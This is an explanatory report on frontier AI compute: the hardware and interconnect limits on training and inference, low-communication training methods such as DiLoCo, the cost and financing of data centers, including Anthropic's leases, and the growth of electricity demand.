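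By this measure a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, as Nexithon Technologies reports, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Part of the difference comes from links between chips. Nvidia sells almost the same chip in groups of 72 (the GB300) and groups of eight (the B300), and each chip in the larger group has 1.9 times the capacity. A chip in a group of eight would therefore have about 13 times the capacity of an H100, and larger memory probably explains much of that. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 685 billion weights don't fit on eight H100s but take up less than a third of the memory on eight B300s.

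Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so inference capacity per FLOP/s grew 1.8 times. The estimates combine the index with sales data and cover all chips sold up to mid-2026. They rely on a model of performance rather than measurements of working data centers. Some of the increase won't repeat, because the move from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 was unusually large, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. But the direction of the result is hard to dispute, and counting capacity in H100-equivalents understates how much inference capacity has grown.

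### From rack to rack and site to site

Chips exchange data over several kinds of interconnect, and speed falls with distance.

| Connection | Speed in each direction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 3.35 TB/s for an H100 and 8 TB/s for a GB300, both directions combined | Under a microsecond |
| Within a server or rack | 450 GB/s per H100, 900 GB/s per GB300 | About 10 microseconds for eight GPUs to combine results |
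| Between racks | 50 GB/s per H100, 100 GB/s per GB300 | About 1 microsecond per message |
| Between sites | Depends on the number of optical fibers, which all the chips share | About 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometers |

NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect, connected eight chips in the H100 generation. Muhammad Zuhair, of the hardware news site Wccftech, reports that it connects 72 in a GB300 rack, with a combined bandwidth of 130 terabytes a second. Chips in different racks communicate over slower networks such as InfiniBand. Developers therefore try to confine the forms of parallelism that need the most communication, which exchange data inside every layer, to a single rack and use the slower links mainly for data parallelism.

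### One gradient exchange

Data parallelism still moves a lot of data. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on 100,000 H100s, with 100 copies of the model each split across 1,000 chips. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 2 terabytes per copy, or 2 gigabytes per chip. Each chip has to combine its gradients with those from the 99 chips that hold the same part of the model in other copies.

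This takes two rounds. In the first, every chip collects one hundredth of the gradients from each of the others and adds them up. In the second, the chips pass the finished sums around until all of them have the full result. In each round a chip receives 99/100 of 2 gigabytes, so in total it receives

2 × (99/100) × 2 GB ≈ 4 GB

At 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 0.08 seconds. With 1,000 copies instead of 100, the fraction would be 999/1,000, so the time would hardly change.

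Training software can overlap most of this time with computation. It calculates gradients from the last layer of the model back to the first, so it can send one layer's gradients while the chip works on the preceding layer. In the example, a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 2.4 seconds to process if the chips reach 40% of their 16-bit peak. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes two-thirds of that, or 1.6 seconds. Only the first layer's exchange can't overlap with computation, because its gradients are computed last. With 100 layers, that exchange takes less than a thousandth of a second.

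The backward pass can fully hide the gradient exchange only if it lasts at least as long. If the batch stays at 16 million tokens as the developer adds copies, each copy processes fewer tokens and its backward pass gets shorter. At 2,000 copies, or two million chips, the backward pass takes 0.08 seconds, which leaves no spare time. A larger batch would lengthen the backward pass, but the developer can usefully enlarge the batch only up to the critical batch size.

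### When does data movement limit a training run?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out how large a training run can get before problems like this waste much of the hardware. They modeled a network as a stack of matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in real language models, and searched for the best way to divide it using every form of parallelism at once.

The limit comes from the shrinking size of each chip's share. Suppose a server handles a block of weights d numbers on a side and processes n tokens at a time. For each pair of matrices in the model, it does 6d²n multiplications and additions and receives 8dn numbers from other servers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but the traffic only to a half. If the server does C multiplications and additions a second and receives B numbers a second, the two take equal time when

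d = 4C / 3B

For a server with eight H100s, C is 3.96 × 10¹⁵ and B is 2 × 10¹¹, so the block must be about 26,400 numbers on a side. A given model and batch contain a limited number of blocks of this size, which limits how many servers can work efficiently. A similar calculation for memory bandwidth gives a minimum n of 591 tokens.

A larger model contains more blocks, but the compute it needs grows faster than their number. For a fixed training time t, the largest efficient run, in FLOP, is

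(1 / 480E) × ((b / L) × (Ct / d²n))²

Here b is the batch size in tokens, L is the number of layers, and E is the model's total number of weights divided by the number each token uses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed three months of training, 4 million tokens per batch, 100 layers, and 20 training tokens per weight. They also assumed that communication overlaps perfectly with computation and that tokens spread evenly among experts, which real systems don't achieve. For servers with eight H100s and a model that uses all its weights, the result is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In their full simulation, where the batch size grows slowly with compute, the decline also starts at around 10²⁸ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about a twentieth of that. If training compute grew fivefold each year, it would close that gap in less than two years.

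Going past this point is possible but expensive. When bandwidth is the limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, ten times as many chips would do about 4.6 times as much work.

Latency, the delay before data arrives, sets a harder limit. Multiplying two matrices takes some minimum time however small they are. On an A100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds, and they allowed the same again for the network. A training step on a model with 100 layers has at least 400 multiplications in sequence, so it takes at least

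400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the run could process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights at 20 tokens per weight. That training would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips would not allow a larger run in the same time, because each step is already as short as it can be. Utilization starts to fall in smaller runs, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

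Newer hardware has raised the first limit more than a hundredfold, to roughly 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is about where latency starts to set the limit instead. This estimate replaces the server of eight H100s in the formula with a rack of 72 GB300s and assumes 100 gigabytes a second per chip between racks. The exact figure is unreliable because the formula depends on the fourth power of d, so if the links between racks were half as fast, the limit would be 16 times lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got about 10³⁰ FLOP for H100s with a special network that extended NVLink beyond a single server.

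SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GPU memory bandwidth doubles or triples with each generation, while memory latency hasn't improved at all. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology similar to today's could cut the combined delay by about tenfold at most, which would permit training runs 100 times as large.

The assumptions about algorithms matter at least as much as the hardware. The largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size, and the assumed 4 million tokens now looks low. Meta reached 16 million with Llama 3, and a batch of that size would raise both limits 16-fold. Mixture-of-experts models could lower the limits. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one in 18.5 of its weights for each token, which would reduce them by that factor unless such models can also use larger batches. Doubling the training time would raise the limits fourfold, while more layers or more training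 tokens per weight would lower them. The 10³¹ limit is therefore a reasonable guide for a developer scaling up 2024's methods unchanged, but developers have already changed several of those methods.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Synchronizing less often also reduces the traffic. DiLoCo, a low-communication training method from Google DeepMind, divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each learner trains independently for H steps, often a hundred or more. The system then subtracts each learner's new weights from its starting weights, averages the differences, and treats the average as a gradient for one larger "outer" step.

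Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00, and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also adds momentum, so the weight moves further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source version from the company Prime Intellect, uses the same inner and outer optimizers.

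DiLoCo divides total traffic by H, the number of steps in a round, but sends it all at once when the round ends. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the traffic out by splitting the weights into fragments, synchronizing them at different steps, and continuing to train while a fragment is in transit. It also sends each number in fewer bits. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) extends the overlap to a whole round, which can last hundreds of steps. Simply applying the other learners' updates a round late made the model worse, but combining those late updates with each learner's own fresh update removed most of the damage.

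Very slow links still leave chips idle much of the time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested models with 1.5 billion weights over connections like those of an ordinary home or office. With DiLoCo, the chips spent 36% of their time computing at 100 megabits a second and 53% at 200. Overlapping communication with five training steps, as Streaming DiLoCo does, raised the share to only 54% at 200 megabits and left it unchanged at 100, because the transfers took far longer than five steps.

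In all these versions, every learner still has to finish its round before any can synchronize, so one broken learner can stop the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Learners send fragments to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can update a fragment with a contribution from a single learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. Learners that have processed more tokens count for more in the average. A learner that fails rejoins later with the current weights.

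In a test with two generations of TPU running at different speeds, waiting for all eight learners left 16% of the machine's time unused. Not waiting at all eliminated the idle time, but the average score on image tasks dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. With a short wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

Douillard and colleagues also simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip breaks down once a year. A cluster of 1.2 million chips would then have a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the cluster's time would go to useful work.

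| Simulated chips | Ordinary data parallelism | Data parallelism that drops failed groups | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo lost almost no quality. One with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens with the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks. A conventionally trained model without failures scored 70.1 and 58.7. Results were also close for models with up to 9 billion weights and for mixture-of-experts models. Decoupled DiLoCo needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training.

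These are small models by current standards. The 5-billion-weight run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of Grok 4's training compute, and the team used thousands of real chips to simulate millions. There is some reason to expect the method to work for larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo's performance changes predictably with model size and that its best batch size is larger than that of ordinary data parallelism. If these findings hold at the frontier, they would also ease the limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated.

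### Linking distant data centers

Low-communication training would let a developer combine data centers that are too far apart to share a fast network. It could also make large runs harder to monitor. In 2025 Epoch AI studied how to link distant data centers into a single 10-gigawatt training system, which would use about 33 times as much power as the first Colossus.

At Colossus's efficiency and 40% utilization, 10 gigawatts would provide about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Suppose ten equal sites train a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token. With a batch of 128 million tokens, the largest that developers have reported for MiniMax-01, a step takes 0.29 seconds. If the sites synchronize at every step, each must receive 3.6 terabytes in that time, or about 100 terabits a second. A pair of optical fibers can carry tens of terabits a second and a cable can hold hundreds of fibers,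 so a company with enough money could build such a network. Distance isn't a serious obstacle either, since light crosses 5,000 kilometers of fiber in 25 milliseconds.

A model with ten times as many weights would not need a faster network, because each step would involve ten times as much data but also take ten times as long. A mixture of experts needs more bandwidth, because the sites have to exchange gradients for all the weights while the chips compute with only a few of them per token. With DeepSeek-V3's proportions, the requirement rises to about 1,850 terabits a second. If the sites synchronized every 100 steps, as DiLoCo can, and spread the transfer over the whole round, they would need 18.5 terabits a second, which a single pair of fibers could carry.

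## What does frontier compute cost, and how is it paid for?

A data center with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, ten of them, linked by fiber into one training system, would cost around $380 billion. Running each one costs only $0.9 billion a year, so developers or their backers pay for most compute before they can use it. The full cost of a year of computing depends on how long the equipment stays useful and what return investors want.

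### A one-gigawatt data center

Epoch AI modeled a typical US site that a large cloud company owns and runs. The site draws all its power from the grid and is filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Actual sites vary, and some estimates are higher. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to a sponsored article in The Information.

To compare up-front spending with running costs, Epoch multiplies it by a capital recovery factor:

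factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The capital recovery factor is the equal annual payment, per dollar borrowed, that repays a loan over n years at an interest rate of r. For r, Epoch uses the average return that investors expect from computer services companies. Its factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. A five-year life and a return of about 6.5%, for example, give a factor of 0.24. On average, 20 of each 24 cents repay the cost of the equipment, and four are the investors' return.

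Epoch puts the total annual cost at $8.5 billion, 60% of it for servers. Its figures imply that the up-front cost, excluding land, includes about $24 billion for servers and networking and $14 billion for buildings, substations and cabling. The table shows how the annual cost changes when only the life of the equipment varies.

| Equipment life | Recovery factor at 6.5% | Servers and networking | Buildings | Running costs | Total per year |
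|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.378 | $9.1 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 5 years | 0.241 | $5.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 7 years | 0.182 | $4.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $7.1 billion |

Epoch's full model gives an annual cost of about $13 billion if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, so the simplified version is about a tenth too low for the three-year lifespan. In both versions, the same building and chips cost nearly twice as much per year with the shorter lifespan.

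Electricity matters much less. Epoch assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. The annual bill is

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

or about 7% of the total. If investors wanted 10% instead of 6.5%, the equipment alone would cost an extra $560 million a year, almost as much as the electricity.

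Developers will pay well above the usual price to get power sooner because leaving a finished data center idle is so expensive. Its capital costs about $630 million a month, which is more than a year of its electricity costs.

### How long chips keep their value

Chips rarely wear out before something better replaces them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore bases depreciation on how fast newer chips improve. If price-performance improves by a factor of g each year, new hardware that can do the work of a t-year-old chip costs 1/gᵗ of the old chip's original price. The paper uses a g of about 1.38, which leaves a chip with 72% of its value after one year.

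The table repeats the calculation for the current trend of 1.49, the rate of 1.78 that buyers got in the 1980s and 1990s, and the annual doubling that followed the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Age of chip | Improvement of 1.49 a year | Improvement of 1.78 a year | Improvement of 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| 3 years | 30% | 18% | 13% |
| 5 years | 14% | 6% | 3% |

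Slower progress in chips is a reason to buy them earlier. Suppose a company wants computing power that costs $1 billion today. If it waits a year, the same computing power will cost $671 million at the current trend, so the company saves $329 million on the chips and $65 million on a year's financing at 6.5%. Buying now makes sense if a year's use of the chips is worth more than these savings, $394 million in total, plus the cost of running the chips. At the older, faster rate of improvement, the savings from waiting would be $503 million.

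A company might care more about finishing a calculation quickly than about saving money. If the calculation takes T years on the hardware its budget can buy today, then waiting w years and buying better hardware for the same money gives a total time of

w + T/gʷ

Waiting for better chips helps only if the training run's length, T, is more than 1/ln g years, where g is the factor by which chips improve each year. That threshold is 2.5 years if g is 1.49 and 1.7 years if g is 1.78. Frontier training runs last months, so at either rate a developer that wants its model soon has no reason to wait.

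All of this assumes that anyone who wants new chips can get them. In 2026 many buyers couldn't, and old chips held their value better than the table suggests. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues had estimated that the first data center's hardware cost about $7 billion. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, and the rent also covers part of the second site, but so high a rent would still be surprising if two-year-old chips had lost half their value.

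Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, says that Nvidia's V100 and A100, from 2017 and 2020, still bring in strong returns. Robbins has an interest in lenders believing this. Still, old chips are cheap to keep running. Assuming Epoch's figures for electricity price, overhead and utilization, an H100 uses about $410 of electricity a year, while the hardware in Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. An owner with spare power has little reason to switch off an old chip, but one short of power might replace it with a chip that does more work per watt.

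If supply catches up with demand, rents will probably fall as new chips improve. To earn 6.5% a year over five years, an owner needs an annual rent of 24% of the purchase price if rents stay level. If rents fall by a factor of 1.49 a year, the first year's rent has to be 44%. Anyone who finances chips assuming level rents is counting on the shortage to last, or on customers to sign contracts long enough to protect the owner's income if it ends.

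### From training runs to company budgets

The cost of a training run is no longer a reasonable summary of what frontier AI costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took $40 million of hardware and energy to train, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. For hardware, the first figure counts only the value lost during the run. At the depreciation rate they used, chips lose about 8% of their value in three months. The owner can use the chips for something else afterward, but someone still has to finance the $800 million purchase.

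Averaged over the models in the study, accelerators made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, the interconnect between servers 17%, and energy 9%. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high, because list prices include the cloud company's profit and large developers usually own their chips or negotiate discounts.

For four models, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. Staff pay, including shares in the company, then made up 29 to 49% of the development cost, and energy only 2 to 6%. Hardware for the whole GPT-4 project cost $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run. The staff estimates are fairly uncertain because they are based on the number of people credited on each model and a guess at how much of their time they spent on it.

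Compute now takes up more of the budget. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion (70%) on compute for research and for serving customers. The share was between 57 and 70% at Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures cover whole companies rather than single models, so they aren't directly comparable with the older study.

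According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), compute and infrastructure cost the company $433 million in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026. That was 58% of the quarter's $17 billion in revenue. Most of the compute doesn't go to paying customers. Serving them cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and research and development cost several times as much. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

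Much of this money goes to Nvidia, which reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so the goods cost Nvidia about a quarter of what it charged for them. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the same products would sell for half as much. That would improve price-performance as much as 1.7 years of progress at the current trend, without better transistors. Nvidia's high margin also helps explain why Google and Amazon design their own chips, and why Anthropic wants to use them.

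### Who lends, who leases and who covers a default

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies buy the chips and buildings, mostly with borrowed money, which lenders provide because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

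The best-documented example is a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several global banks, lend the money to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the racks of TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to repay the lenders. The racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs and earns money when Google deploys more of them, guarantees most of the debt.

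| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If the average interest rate is about 6% and Anthropic's rent repays everything in equal payments over five years, the rent is about $8.2 billion a year.

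If Anthropic defaulted while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of it, Broadcom would owe them the remaining $15 billion, and the B lenders would lose their $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would get $2 billion back. The real exposure should be smaller, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Anthropic starts paying before all of them have arrived. Broadcom's reported maximum liability is $29 billion.

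The A2 lenders accept a rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders. The B loan shows that some investors will take a direct risk on Anthropic and on the resale value of the chips, though only for 13% of the total and at a much higher rate.

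Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data center capacity for Anthropic's TPUs across five sites. They will rent it to Fluidstack, which will lease it to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the interest rate at one site, Lake Mariner in New York, is 7.75%. Epoch AI thinks lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise. An unfinished building is also worse collateral than working chips.

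Slower chip progress makes deals like these easier to arrange because the equipment being financed holds its value longer. At the current trend, TPUs in a five-year lease keep 45% of their value after two years, whereas they would keep 32% at the rate of progress of the 1980s and 1990s.

### Can companies keep raising the money?

Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. When Anthropic announced the project behind these loans in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, yet investors lent it and its partners nearly $50 billion, much of it before its revenue rose sharply. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The lenders and Broadcom also want to finance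 more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028, and Forkast reports that a $36 billion follow-up is already in preparation.

Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In June, Epoch AI had compared the capex of these companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, and the two trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026.

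The forecast was about right. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of that quarter's results, gives each company's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch expected it to turn negative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
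| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $26.1 billion more than they took in during the quarter, and free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than their trends implied. The quarter may not be representative, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union, Amazon usually collects most of its cash at the end of the year, and Microsoft's result looked better partly because suppliers delivered some capacity late. But the rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including these four, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

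None of them is about to run out of money. All four are profitable, and Meta alone holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (Axios, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the four companies and Oracle had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling new shares, according to *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* (The Decoder). These companies used to pay for data centers out of their own earnings, but now they have to convince outside investors. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its results, and Meta's fell 7%.

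Epoch AI's argument is persuasive for 2026 and perhaps 2027, but the Anthropic loans are weaker evidence for later years. Most of the lending depended on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, and Google's parent company now spends more than it takes in. The lenders' protections could also fail together. A slump in demand for AI would make Anthropic more likely to default, lower the price of used TPUs, and reduce Broadcom's sales just as the lenders called on its guarantee.

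Anthropic's contracts leave it exposed to such a slump. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion, which would not cover those payments, even before salaries and other costs. Anthropic can cover a shortfall for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its revenue is still growing fast. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Many customers can also cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of the rent whether or not it uses the chips.

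Long leases partly make up for this risk, because a developer that leases too little in advance has to pay high prices for whatever compute is left or turn customers away. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, mainly because it had bought compute at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

### How many firms can compete?

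Cottier and colleagues warned in 2024 that rising costs would leave only a handful of companies and governments able to train frontier models. That was broadly right, although leasing has lowered the barrier in one respect, by letting a developer use a gigawatt of compute without having $38 billion. The developer has to convince someone that it can pay about $8.5 billion a year, plus the owner's profit. Anthropic did this with far less revenue than any of the technology giants.

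Few others could do the same. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer without large revenues needs a guarantor, and the companies able to guarantee tens of billions of dollars are mostly those that sell chips and cloud computing, so they can choose which developers to support. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and supply it with compute, but they also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first. Anthropic plans to lease more dedicated data centers partly to depend on them less, though Google and Amazon are helping to finance the plan.

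The market for compute is less concentrated than the market for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably a little over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of 1 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. Together with Meta's AI lab, these four probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other work. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world total. If the two started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

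Slower improvement in chips also makes it harder to catch up. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. With the same algorithms, and with price-performance improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, a follower could repeat the run three years later for about $150 million. At the rate of improvement of the 1980s and 1990s, it would cost $89 million. Better algorithms reduce both figures, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek's show that a developer can stay fairly close to the frontier on a much smaller budget. But a company that wants to lead has to pay today's prices and sign most of the contracts before it knows whether its customers will stay.

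## Why has electricity become a constraint?

AI developers add computing capacity faster than chips become more efficient, so their data centers need more power every year. Electricity makes up only about 7% of the annual cost of a large site, but a developer can often finish a data center before anyone can deliver power to it.

### How power grows with compute

A watt is one joule per second, so

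power = operations per second / operations per joule

At its 8-bit peak, an H100 does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or about 2.9 × 10¹² operations per joule. A million H100s need 700 megawatts for the chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that in a frontier data center at full load, the rest of the server adds 53% to the GPUs' power, network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to that total, and cooling and electrical losses add another 40%. The whole site would therefore need about

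700 MW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 1,700 MW

The first two factors describe Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, so the result is only approximate for H100s. The overhead for cooling and losses also varies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that it adds 20% to computing power, rather than 40%, for companies such as Google and Amazon. With a one-gigawatt connection, the lower overhead leaves 833 megawatts for computing instead of 714, but an operator can make this improvement only once.

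The leading AI chips do about 40% more operations per joule each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Newer data on whole sites show a similar improvement. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Capacity therefore grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, which implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.43.

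The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4, power has to grow by

2.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.86

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At these rates, it would reach 56 gigawatts a year later. This projection assumes that the average chip in use improves as fast as the leading ones, which may be optimistic while old chips stay in service.

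Under Dennard's 1974 scaling rules, energy efficiency would rise by a factor of about 1.67 a year, and the same growth in computing would take 47 gigawatts. That would save nine gigawatts in one year, but power use would still rise by more than half.

### Records and projections

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the record for IT power at a single site since mid-2024, updated with its November 2026 figures.

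| Date | Data center | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 |

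Colossus 2 still held the record in September with 946 megawatts, lost it in October and regained it in November. The order of the top two is uncertain, because about one in five of Epoch's estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The ten-month doubling time comes from a fitted trend, but the record doubled about every 12 months when measured only from the first row to the last.

The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. If the record doubled every ten months, it would be about 4,200 megawatts by then. Epoch counts planned sites only after construction starts, so a bigger one could still appear, but its developer would have to start building very soon.

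The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Their average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Data centers, including those that don't run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are giving AI tasks that need more energy. Generating a video or running a coding agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

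Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year. With chips improving 40% a year, that would allow AI compute to grow only 1.7 times a year, far below the recent rate of 2.6 times. Either compute growth will slow sharply or the IEA's projection is too low. The IEA does expect a slowdown, because of shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment, and its forecast for 2025 was accurate.

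Projections for the United States are much steeper. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 649 in 2030, or 11.8%. They multiplied the number of servers companies are likely to buy by the power each draws. Their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, and much of the uncertainty is about how busy inference servers will be. If these servers run at 30% of their capability and draw 30% of their rated power while idle, instead of 20% in each case, the estimate rises to 782 terawatt-hours.

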